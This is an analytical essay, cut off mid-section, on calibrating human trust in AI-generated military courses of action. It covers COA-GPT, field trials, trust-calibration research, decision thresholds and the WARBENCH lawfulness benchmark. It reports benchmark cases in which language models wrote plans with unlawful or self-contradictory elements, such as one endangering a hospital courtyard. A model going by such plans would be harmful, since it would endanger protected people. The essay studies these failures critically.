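# How human planners should calibrate trust in machine-generated courses of action

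## What machine-generated courses of action are and where planners meet them

A course of action is one possible way of carrying out a mission, and it specifies who does what, when, where and why. The officers on a commander's staff usually draft several, compare them and recommend one. They have traditionally done this by hand, at a map, over hours or days. Software can now produce a draft in seconds, and the planner who receives it has to decide how much weight to give it.

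The idea of generating courses of action by machine predates language models. *Course of Action Analysis within an Effects-Based Operational Context* (2001), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described models for automated option development, including a model of the adversary, which combat simulations of the time lacked. Language models accept ordinary mission documents and return prose, so a staff no longer has to build a formal model of the battlefield before asking for an option.

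### From mission to decision

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an Army manual that later editions of Field Manual 5-0 replaced, listed seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis, comparison, approval, and orders production. The later editions keep this sequence. Joint Publication 5-0, which governs planning by headquarters that command several services, follows nearly the same steps, from planning initiation to a finished plan or order.

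Suppose a brigade is ordered to seize a bridge by dawn. On receipt of the mission, the staff gathers the order, the maps and the commander's first guidance. In mission analysis, it defines the problem by listing the tasks the order names or implies, the limits, the facts, the assumptions and the risks. Intelligence officers estimate what the enemy will probably do. The staff then develops options, perhaps a fast move down the main road and a slower one through a valley. It wargames each option, playing it move by move against an opponent to find where it fails, and compares those that survive. The commander approves one, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander has approved an option, the staff writes the order.

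A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that mistakes made early in this sequence become more of a problem as planning continues. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) singles out the estimate of the enemy. If that estimate is wrong, the manoeuvre plans based on it may fail however well the staff drew them up.

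Army doctrine gives a staff five tests for screening an option before wargaming it. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) lists them as suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness. The valley route's results on these tests are roughly as follows.

- It is suitable if it would accomplish the mission, here by putting enough force on the bridge before dawn. Brender sets the bar at the point where the friendly side is more likely to win than not.
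- It is feasible if the brigade has, or can get, the troops, fuel, vehicles and time that it needs.
- It is acceptable if the bridge is worth the probable cost and risk.
- It is distinguishable if it differs in substance from the other options, and is not the road plan with a new start time.
- It is complete if it covers the whole operation, including what the artillery, the engineers and the supply units do.

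These tests require different kinds of knowledge. Feasibility is the easiest to hand to a machine because a staff can check it largely by counting. Suitability depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do. Acceptability depends on how much loss the commander will tolerate for the bridge, and that figure isn't in any database.

Brender also explains why doctrine calls for more than one option. Because each option could have worked, the rejected ones remain useful as fallback plans if circumstances change or as believable deceptions. He complains that in practice staffs often produce the option the commander already wanted, plus two throwaways. A generator can fill those two slots with no effort from the staff. If it only rewords the first option, the commander still has one option, and this is harder to notice on the briefing slide than it was with the throwaways.

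Planners may meet machine output well before anyone asks a machine for a course of action. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how their brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and another drafted parts of the mission analysis. A third worked from a transcript of the plans officer talking through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format. The executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions for the staff to answer. The brigade produced three full orders, each in about twenty-three hours.

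The staff put the tools aside to develop options, and the plans officer built the concepts by hand with the commander and the operations officer. The three captains call this the most important finding of the rotation because option development settles where to mass combat power, what the reserve does and how much risk to run. This is a participants' account with no comparison group, so it cannot show that hand-built options were better. The staff also still depended on the machine in step two, so an implied task that the extraction tool missed would be missing from every hand-built option unless someone read the original order.

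### Three ways to produce an option

Search and optimisation start from a model that people have built. For a route, this is usually a graph: points on the map, links between them, and a cost on each link. The program looks for the chain of links with the lowest total. Where planners care about several things at once, they give each a weight. A simple version for the brigade might be:

cost = minutes of travel + 100 × chance of detection

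Suppose the road takes 40 minutes with a 30% chance of detection, and the valley takes 55 minutes with a 10% chance. If each minute and each percentage point adds one point to a route's penalty, the road totals 70 and the valley 65, so the program returns the valley. Other weights could change the choice. *Course of Action (COA) Generation for Robotic Military Ground Vehicles* (2025) reports thousands of such options for military ground vehicles, with varying results on energy, time and detection, and lists graph-based methods among the traditional ways of generating them.

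Such a program calculates reliably, but its model can be wrong. If an enemy observation post missing from the map raises the valley's true chance of detection to 20%, the valley's score should be 75, and the road was the better choice. The output doesn't show this error, and generating a thousand more options from the same map would repeat it. The program may also optimise the wrong quantity. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls the American use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would not have measured the enemy's determination to keep fighting.

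Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-built costs with a simulator and a score. The program plays simulated battles, collects points, and adjusts itself to make the commands that led to high scores more likely. It learns a policy, a rule that gives a command for every situation, and training pushes that policy towards the highest expected total score over a whole battle. Training takes many battles. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, compared their system with one that had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, with 35 copies of the game running in parallel.

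A policy of this kind fits its simulator, including the simulator's faults. If the simulated enemy never leaves its trenches, a plan with an open flank scores as well as one with a guarded flank, so training does not favor the guarded one. Gallitelli lists this overfitting among the main dangers of AI in planning. Goecks and Waytowich add that such systems train under fixed conditions and cannot immediately adjust to new forces or terrain. The output is also hard to review because it is a stream of small commands to individual units, with no concept or reasons attached. Park and colleagues count this lack of explanation as a serious concern where officers must justify a decision.

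Developers train a language model in advance on a very large body of text. At planning time, the staff puts the mission, forces, terrain and some passages of doctrine into a prompt, and the model writes an option in reply. A new mission requires a new prompt but no retraining, which is why the model can produce options quickly. But it can describe a road march without checking fuel, distance or bridge capacity. Unless someone connects it to a tool that does those checks, the option is based on what similar plans usually contain.

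The typical error is therefore a false detail in well-written text. The brigade staff at Fort Polk caught wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map by which units coordinate their advance), and control measures with plausible names that did not exist in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by thirty to sixty minutes, which is about as long as the entire 40-minute march to the bridge. The errors occurred even though people had supplied the tactical concept, and section chiefs found them by refusing to treat any output as validated. An officer can find errors like these by checking the order or measuring the map, but has no similar reference for identifying a weak concept.

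Real systems often mix these methods. Park and colleagues classify the field somewhat differently, with a separate class for older rule-based systems, and propose an architecture that combines explicit doctrinal rules with learned components. Reviewers need to check each part of a mixed system separately: the map and weights for a search program, the simulator and score for a learned policy, and the facts and numbers for a language model.

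### COA-GPT, step by step

COA-GPT, from the US Army's research laboratory, shows how a language model and a simulator can work together. The 2024 version ran on two variants of GPT-4 that are now several generations old, so its scores are out of date. Its design is still instructive because the published appendix includes the whole prompt.

The model received a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of forces. The mission was for friendly units to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges, and the force list gave the type and exact position of all 16 friendly and 17 hostile units. One variant also received an image of the map with the forces marked. Finding the enemy is a large part of a real staff's work, but the model already had every enemy position.

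The prompt told the model to act as a commander's assistant. It included a few sentences of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks, and it allowed two commands: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. It also included a template in which the model had to describe its strategy and explain why the option was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. The model therefore had to state that its own option passed four of the five doctrinal tests. The prompt reduced the fifth, completeness, to a requirement that every friendly unit receive one command. The request in the appendix is for a single option, so the model had no other option to distinguish it from.

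The template itself contains errors. One sample line uses a command that is not on the permitted list, and another gives an aviation unit an order that carries an infantry unit's identification number. These errors are harmless there, but readers tend to skim over such errors in tidy, structured text.

Within seconds the model returned a named option with a short summary and a command for each unit, and the software drew these as arrows on a map. Two rounds of human feedback followed. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two instructions for every option. The first told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to hold one bridge with the scout unit alone and to send the remaining ground forces, in two groups, against the two enemy artillery units. Scores rose and varied less after these rounds. Since the instructions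 contained the tactical idea, the gain shows that the model could follow a good correction. The experiment did not test whether a commander would have noticed that an unfamiliar option needed one.

The last step was simulation in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*, with game units standing in for tanks, infantry and aircraft. An option gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed, destroyed one opponent and was then destroyed would leave its side 10 points ahead. None of the listed terms awarded points for taking the objective, which was the mission. The enemy followed a script in which ground forces moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired on whatever came into range, while aviation flew a set patrol.

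On this score, the text-only version beat every earlier AI system on average, before any feedback, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean. But friendly losses were higher than for the other methods and the expert, and the expert also destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses were higher because COA-GPT issued one set of orders at the start, while the others could give new commands throughout. That explanation is fair, but the same difference affects the comparison with the expert. The 3.4% does not compare a machine planner with a human planner, because the expert was playing the game with mouse and keyboard, not writing a plan.

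Each version produced five options and ran each one ten times, for fifty battles in all. The game is mostly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich note, and the variation came from differences among the options, so the fifty battles are effectively a sample of only five plans. The evidence supports the claim that a language model with complete information can write executable orders that score well against an enemy who does not adapt. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that the options are "strategically sound." Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic opponent as future work.

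The method also applies outside the military. A year earlier the same pair had built *DisasterResponseGPT*, which takes a description of an emergency, adds disaster-response guidelines to the prompt and returns several plans of action within seconds for the user to refine. An emergency manager who receives these plans for a flood or a fire is in much the same position as the brigade staff. The manager has no enemy trying to deceive them, but still has to find out whether the road to the shelter is open.

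By July 2026, COA-GPT had moved from a game to a field exercise. According to an Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, it was used at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July. Leaders at several levels could now show their intent by drawing on a shared map, and researchers could swap components without rebuilding the system. The release describes cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no error rates, measures of option quality or comparison with an unaided staff. It calls the system experimental and a testbed. The release does show that soldiers have used COA-GPT in the field and that the Army wants to learn from their feedback.

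### What is in use or on trial in late 2026

Several American programmes now make similar tools available to planners, but the public evidence for them is uneven. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced a prototype contract for Thunderforge, led by the company Scale AI, to bring AI agents into planning at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The award shows what the department intends to build but provides no evidence about the options the tools generate.

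Agent Network is newer and more ambitious. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon launched it in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while leaving target selection to people. The commentary includes no test results for it. GenAI.mil is a general platform that gives the defence workforce access to commercial language models. In August 2026, the department added a version of ChatGPT to it for planning and logistics work that involves many documents. Planners may come to encounter machine-generated courses of action more often through general chatbots like this than through purpose-built tools. An officer can ask a chatbot for three courses of action at any time, but without the templates, map displays or simulators that come with a purpose-built tool.

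Fewer uses have been demonstrated. They include the Fort Irwin exercise, the Fort Polk rotation with its hand-built options, and a 2025 Air Force trial at Nellis Air Force Base, where software drafted options in under a minute from data the vendor had already cleaned. In all three, people used the tools under exercise or trial conditions. None shows how the options would have fared against an enemy trying to corrupt the data or cut the network.

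Even less is documented outside the United States. The same commentary reports that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among the country's officers. This gives a motive but no evidence of how well the systems perform. In South Korea, Park and colleagues, two of whom work for the defence ministry and its research agency, have published a design that runs from the study of terrain and enemy to the choice of an option. The design is a proposal and does not describe a fielded system. They add that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature other countries' systems are.

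## What it means for trust to be calibrated

When officers say they trust a planning tool, they may mean that its options are good, that they believe its options are good, or that they use them. Any one of these can be true without the others. Trustworthiness is how good a system's options are for a given kind of problem under given conditions. Trust is a planner's estimate of that trustworthiness. Reliance is whether the planner adopts, checks, amends or rejects an option. If software gives a brigade staff a plan for seizing a bridge, the operations officer's belief that the plan will probably work is trust, and sending it to the battalions is reliance. The software's trustworthiness is how often such plans work in that situation, which possibly nobody on the staff knows.

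Researchers studying cockpits, ships and factories drew these distinctions long before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three problems that arise when people work with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, which they traced largely to false alarms. Designers often caused these by ignoring how rare the danger was. Suppose a program checks 1,000 routes, one of them mined, and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It raises about ten false alarms for each real one, and officers soon stop reading the alarms. Abuse is automating a task without regard for the people who will have to work with the result. A headquarters would do this if it bought a program to generate courses of action and left its planners nothing to do but approve them.

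The terms misuse and disuse describe an operator's behaviour but not the beliefs behind it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances permit. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to set it up.

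Behaviour is therefore not a direct measure of trust. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) nevertheless treats observed reliance as trust, because there is no definite way to measure what people think of their machine teammates. This is reasonable in an experiment but risky in a headquarters, where a staff that adopts nine machine options out of ten may believe in them, or may doubt them but have no time to write its own. Evidence about the tool might change the behaviour of a staff that believes in the options, but a staff that lacks time needs more officers or an earlier start.

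*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It concluded that people's ratings of their trust in a system do not show whether they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Someone may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

### Calibration and resolution

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. A planner's trust in a machine-generated option can be expressed as the probability they assign to its being sound, meaning that a competent and fully informed staff would judge it fit to execute. If a planner gives many options an 80% chance of being sound, the planner is calibrated at that level when about 80% of them are. Calibration can be tested only on groups of options. One bad plan doesn't show that 80% was the wrong figure, since the planner expected one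 in five to be bad.

*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, continuously subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the person's estimated trust. For example, a planner who puts the chance at 90% when the true figure is 70% has a gap of plus 20 points. A positive gap larger than a set tolerance is over-trust, and a negative gap larger than the same tolerance is under-trust. The paper recommends a smaller tolerance where the risk is higher.

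Good calibration isn't enough to make someone a good judge of plans. If 80 of 100 options are sound, a planner who says "80%" about every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them. Suppose a colleague gives 50 of the options a 96% chance and the other 50 a 64% chance, and 48 of the first group and 32 of the second turn out to be sound. The colleague is just as well calibrated, and has also shown the commander which half is less likely to be sound. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, large differences in the quality of the options produce only small differences in trust.

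A reviewer can get a respectable score despite weak resolution. Suppose a reviewer assesses 100 machine-generated options, 80 of them sound, and decides as follows.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Rejected | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She judges 82 of the 100 options correctly, accepting 76 sound ones and rejecting 6 unsound ones. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would be right 80 times. She catches only 6 of the 20 unsound options, even though 82% accuracy sounds competent. Her approval is also weak evidence. Of the 90 options she accepts, 76 are sound, so her approval raises the chance that an option is sound only from 80% to 84%. Her rejections are more informative, since 6 of the 10 options she rejects are unsound, but she seldom rejects anything.

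The accuracy figure overstates her judgment because most of the options were good to begin with. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported this kind of figure, the accuracy of final decisions. They point out that this measure alone cannot distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who went along with it. Most of those experiments also used other measures that separate the two. But 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so they are weak evidence about trained staff officers.

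How often people follow the machine is an even weaker sign of whether their trust is calibrated. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They end up right every time if they override it only when it is wrong, but just a third of the time if they override it only when it is right. Similarly, if 80 of the 100 options are sound, a reviewer who accepts 80 might have accepted all the sound ones, or she might have rejected 20 sound ones and accepted all 20 bad ones.

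### Why one level of trust in "the system" is not enough

A planner who knows where the system tends to fail can more easily sort good options from bad. Lee and See call this specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it varies with the part of the system or the task, and temporal specificity when it varies as conditions change. A planner might rightly trust a tool's march tables but distrust its forecast of the enemy's reserve, or trust a whole option at noon but trust it much less at dusk, after the radio link that supplied enemy positions has gone down.

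Suppose the 100 options consist of 60 road marches, of which 57 are sound, and 40 river crossings against a defending enemy, of which 23 are sound. The total is still 80. A planner who trusts every option at 80% is too suspicious of the marches, which are sound 95% of the time, and far too confident about the crossings, which are sound 58% of the time. The overall figure also depends on the mix of work. If the next 100 problems consist of 20 marches and 80 crossings, and the tool does each kind as well as before, about 65 of its options will be sound, and a planner who still trusts it at 80% will be overconfident.

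Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives an economist's account of this unevenness. He compares an AI system to a bridge whose supports are the problems it can solve and whose planks sag where the supports are far apart. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate a weighted average of at most 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the 5-metre average reported by an engineer would appear safe. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. A walker who can see the supports can use the short spans and avoid the rest, and so gets some value even from the original bridge.

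This model is theoretical and assumes that problems fall evenly along the bridge. That assumption may be too optimistic in war, since an enemy who learned where a tool was weak would try to create problems of that sort. Still, the model explains why a planner may learn little about the problem at hand from a better average score.

Military writing on the subject doesn't always make this distinction. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), an Air Force study, rates language models on character, competence and control, and uses weighted scores to compare their fitness for military decision support. Such a ranking can help a department choose which model to license, but it doesn't show whether a planner should adopt a particular river crossing plan. Perry also describes test methods that break performance down by type of task, and those results could be more useful to a staff than the weighted score.

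The right amount of reliance also varies between deployments. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulated a rule for choosing between a worker's answer and an AI's. With the stronger AI, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70%, and the rule was more accurate than the workers. The paper warns against assuming the same benefit elsewhere, because the gain from greater trust depended on how capable the AI was. A staff that learned to defer to a strong model in nine of ten disagreements would therefore have to relearn how often to defer when the software changed.

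### When to adopt an option

Even a planner with perfectly calibrated trust must weigh the value of success against the loss from failure when deciding whether to execute an option. Let p be the probability that the option is sound, V the value of executing a sound option, and L the loss from executing an unsound one. Let F be the value of the fallback, which is whatever the staff would do without the machine's option, such as following its own plan or a rehearsed drill. F may be negative, because going without the option can also lose lives or ground.

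If the staff adopts the option, it gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Adoption is the better choice on average when

pV − (1 − p)L > F

Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + F, so the staff should adopt when

p > (L + F) / (L + V)

Suppose a sound plan for the bridge gains 1 point, an unsound one loses 4, and waiting is safe and scores 0. The threshold is (4 + 0) / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Now suppose the brigade is under artillery fire and would lose 1 point by waiting. The threshold falls to (4 − 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.6.

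Two planners, one in each position, might both correctly put the chance that the option is sound at 70%. Adopting it would then be worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5 points on average. The planner whose brigade is safe should reject it, because waiting loses no points. The planner under fire should adopt it, because waiting loses a whole point. They trust the machine equally, and each relies on it correctly, but an inspector who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that one of them was miscalibrated.

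*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reaches a similar result without the algebra, using the example of a commuter deciding whether to follow a navigation system. The commuter must weigh the likely results of following it against those of staying on the usual road. A commuter who judges the navigation system accurately can still choose badly by misjudging the usual road. Similarly, a staff that overrates its own fallback plan sets the threshold too high and rejects machine options it should have used, however well it understands the machine.

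The same payoffs measure the reviewer more fairly than her 82% accuracy does. With V = 1, L = 4 and F = 0, accepting all 100 options gains 80 points from the sound ones and loses 80 on the unsound ones, for a net of zero. Her choices gain 76 and lose 56, for a net of 20, so her review is worth having at these stakes. If each unsound plan lost 9 points instead, the threshold would rise to 0.9, but only 84% of the options she accepts are sound. Her choices would then lose 50 points overall, and the staff would do better to use its fallback every time.

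With perfect hindsight, she would accept the 80 sound options and no others, for 80 points, so at L = 4 she is 60 points below the maximum. If she had still accepted 90 options but always preferred sound ones, she would have taken all 80 sound options and 10 unsound ones, for 40 points. So 40 points of her shortfall come from accepting too many options and the other 20 from accepting the wrong ones.

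This division comes from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which calls the two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss. The paper studies a person choosing between their own answer and an AI's when the two differ. Its benchmark is the best anyone could do with the information available at the time, which is fairer than hindsight and would make her avoidable loss smaller than 60. The paper suggests that people who misjudge the AI's accuracy may need to see its test results, while people who know its accuracy but still choose the wrong cases in which to rely on it may need a better display of the evidence or a stronger reason to study it.

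Their framework also corrects a common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, because planners don't know at the time which advice is correct. Suppose a brigade's threshold for adopting an option is an 80% chance that it is sound. If the brigade adopts an option with a true 90% chance and it proves unsound, the staff was unlucky but did not over-rely.

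An error in trust does harm when it puts the planner's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a planner believes an option has a 95% chance of being sound when the true figure is 85%. The planner adopts it, as a perfectly informed colleague would, so the mistake does no harm. Another planner believes 85% when the truth is 75%, also adopts, and loses a quarter of a point on average compared with waiting. Both are 10 percentage points too confident, so the gap that *CRiDiT* calculates would be the same for both. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure that separates such cases, the payoff that people lose by taking a stated probability at face value. By that standard, a staff should be most careful about its estimate when it lies near the threshold.

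### Can planners supply the numbers?

An experienced officer may object that nobody in a command post knows p to two decimal places, or can say what a lost company is worth in points. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a more fundamental version of this objection. They accept trust calibration for "small-world" problems, where people can list the choices and the possible outcomes. In a "large-world" problem, the list itself is uncertain, and the goals may be too. They specifically criticize Guo and colleagues' framework, arguing that it works only once somebody has settled what the decision is.

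Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified, since it correctly measured the distance. But the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced, and comparing the lengths of the paths leaves out those options. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, raises a related doubt about judging plans by a system's reliability.

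The staff only has to know whether the plan's chance of success is above or below the threshold, which answers the officer's complaint about precision. The rule also reduces to one question about values, which is how often a plan can fail and still be better than waiting. With the bridge payoffs and a safe brigade, the threshold of 0.8 means the commander would accept up to one failure in five. Under fire, the commander would accept up to two in five. A commander who has never assigned points to anything can still say whether a plan that fails one time in five is better than waiting.

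Rough ranges are often enough to decide whether to adopt a course of action. Suppose the staff thinks a river crossing has a 50% to 70% chance of being sound, the loss from failure would be four to ten times the gain from success, and waiting is worth 0. The threshold for adopting the crossing is then between 80% and 91%. Even the highest estimate falls below that range, so the staff can reject the crossing without agreeing on exact figures. Now suppose a supply route has an 85% to 95% chance of being sound, the loss from failure would be at most twice the gain from success, and waiting is worth 0 or less. The threshold is at most 67%, which is below even the lowest estimate, so the staff should adopt the route.

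Wisniewski and colleagues make a similar point about outcomes, which they say people can often simply rank as good, better and best. But a ranking alone is too coarse for the adoption rule. If the staff knows only that a sound plan beats waiting and that waiting beats a failed plan, it can place the threshold only somewhere between 0 and 1, which it already knew. It also needs a rough idea of how much worse the failure would be.

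A range doesn't settle every case. If the staff puts p between 0.7 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, p could be above or below the threshold. The arithmetic is still useful because it identifies an option that deserves a closer look, provided that the likely benefit of looking outweighs the effort.

This only partly answers Benk and Sokol's objection. The fallback in the formula can include waiting, scouting or asking for help, so it can cover the hiker's better choices. But whatever the value of p, somebody has to think of those choices first. The formula also can't correct a definition of "sound" that leaves out shelter from the storm. The adoption rule is therefore safest late in planning, after people have worked out the problem for themselves. The staff should also agree on their fallback and how bad failure would be before anyone opens the machine's draft, so that a persuasive draft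 can't change those judgments.

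## What makes a plan good when there is no answer key

A planner who gives an option an 80% chance of being sound needs to know what counts as sound. Nobody can look this up, and officers use the word "good" for at least five different qualities, any of which a plan can have without the others.

- A viable plan passes the doctrinal test of feasibility, so the brigade has the means to carry it out.
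- A lawful plan keeps to the law of armed conflict and to the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire.
- A complete plan covers the whole operation, including tasks that the order only implies.
- A plan is sound on what was known if a competent, fully informed staff would have judged it fit to execute at the time.
- A successful plan achieves the mission when the brigade executes it.

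A staff can assess whether a plan is viable, lawful, complete and sound before the operation begins, but not whether it will succeed. A plan can be viable, lawful and complete without being sound. For example, a plan to attack the enemy's strongest position in daylight might have enough fuel, break no law and give every unit a task, and still be a bad bet.

Suppose two brigades each have to seize a bridge by dawn. The northern staff measures its route, checks the fuel and has three independent reports that the enemy's reserve is 30 kilometres away. At midnight a flash flood drives part of that reserve out of its camp and onto the brigade's route, and the attack fails. The southern staff sends its column past an enemy observation post because nobody has read the report on the post. Fog that nobody forecast hides the column, and the brigade takes the bridge. Only the northern plan was sound,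 even though it was the one that failed.

Luck makes a single result a poor test of a plan. Suppose a northern plan has an 80% chance of success and a southern plan has a 40% chance, and neither attack affects the other. The better plan succeeds and the worse one fails 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). Both plans have the same result 44% of the time, and in the remaining 8% only the worse plan succeeds. The better plan's advantage would show over many operations, but a staff usually executes just one of its options and never learns how the others would have done.

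### Pfaff's argument against reliability

Developers can test much of an AI system's code by running it. The Washington research institute CSIS, in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, argues that military options have no equally direct measure, because success means balancing several things, including risk to the mission and risk to the force. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, goes further and doubts that reliability is the right standard for plans.

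1. A system is reliable if tests show that it gives accurate and repeatable results under the conditions in which people will use it.
2. This standard works when someone can check the output. If a program labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, a scout can go and look, and developers can retrain a program that is often wrong.
3. Nobody can check a plan, or a forecast of the enemy's intentions, in this way beforehand. The result may not settle the matter afterwards either, since a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern in the data.
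4. People, software, maps and procedures produce a plan together, so the accuracy of the software is only one influence on the decision.
5. Commanders should therefore judge how well the whole human-machine system fits the environment in which it has to work.

Pfaff takes the distinction between checkable and uncheckable questions from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call them puzzles and mysteries. More data and computing power help solve a puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, but a mystery, such as what the enemy commander will do next, has no objectively correct answer to find in the data.

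He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly. Inferential fit is whether people and machine together reach plausible explanations that suit the situation. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback then corrects the system's picture of the world. The staff reassesses all three in each planning cycle and watches for drift.

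The argument works well against giving "the planning tool" a single reliability score, but it's less convincing as a reason to give up on measuring reliability. Representational fit includes accuracy, so a staff has to count errors to assess it. Pfaff also gives no scale for any kind of fit, and his method relies on repetition. He compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses, and notes that predators need to catch only enough of their prey to survive. That comparison assumes many attempts, and a brigade may get only one at the bridge.

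A plan that nobody can verify as a whole still contains many smaller claims that people can check. An engineer can compare a bridge's load limit with a tank's weight, a lawyer can see whether a target list includes a hospital, and a planner can see whether the draft leaves out an observation post. In Kay and King's terms, the whole plan is a mystery and the checkable claims are puzzles. Air Force trials called DASH have scored machine-made options for viability, and two benchmarks published in 2026 try to measure lawfulness and completeness.

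### Scoring lawfulness

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests nine language models by asking them to command one side in 136 scenarios, which are based on conflicts since 1945 with the names of countries and places removed. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists, and three AI judges marked each answer against them by majority vote. The compliance score measures how often a model's recommendation respected a legal limit when one applied.

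Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored lowest, at 31%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in the test, so the scores apply to models from early 2026 at the latest.

Even 92% is low for lawfulness, because one unlawful strike disqualifies a plan. If a campaign has ten legal limits and a model has an independent 92% chance of staying within each, it stays within all ten only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

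The models that named more of the applicable limits also broke fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.6 named 90% of the limits and Llama-3.2-3B named 25%. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because a model fails to identify a limit. A correlation across nine models is weak evidence for this, since large models do better than small ones at almost everything. Their comparison of the same models with and without extended reasoning is more persuasive. In the five models capable of it, extended reasoning raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This reasoning often included written checks, such as whether a target was a protected site.

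A plan can state a limit and still break it. In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital, and a dust storm has cut visibility. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a confident plan with a code name, three timed phases and a section on humanitarian law. The plan barred tanks from firing explosive shells at the building in case it collapsed onto the hospital. But it also had snipers shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which Li and colleagues point out could set off explosions in the hospital's courtyard. The plan also depended on rebels believing a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, even though it listed the helicopters as grounded by the storm. A reader who checked only for a section on the law would have found a good one and could have missed both problems.

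The design of WARBENCH may also inflate the models' scores. The published sample prompt describes the hospital and tells the model to address proportionality, whereas a real order might mention the hospital only in an annex. All three AI judges are among the nine tested models, and Li and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on only 27 scenarios. The paper also dates the testing to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, in March. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the large gap between the small models and the rest.

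The comparison with human experts is small but still useful for the argument about scoring plans. Five models acting as judges matched the experts in 85% to 93% of cases when they used the checklists, and in 67% to 78% when they gave an open legal opinion on the same answers. Dividing a broad question into narrow ones brought their marking closer to the experts', as we would expect if the reply to Pfaff is right.

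### Scoring completeness

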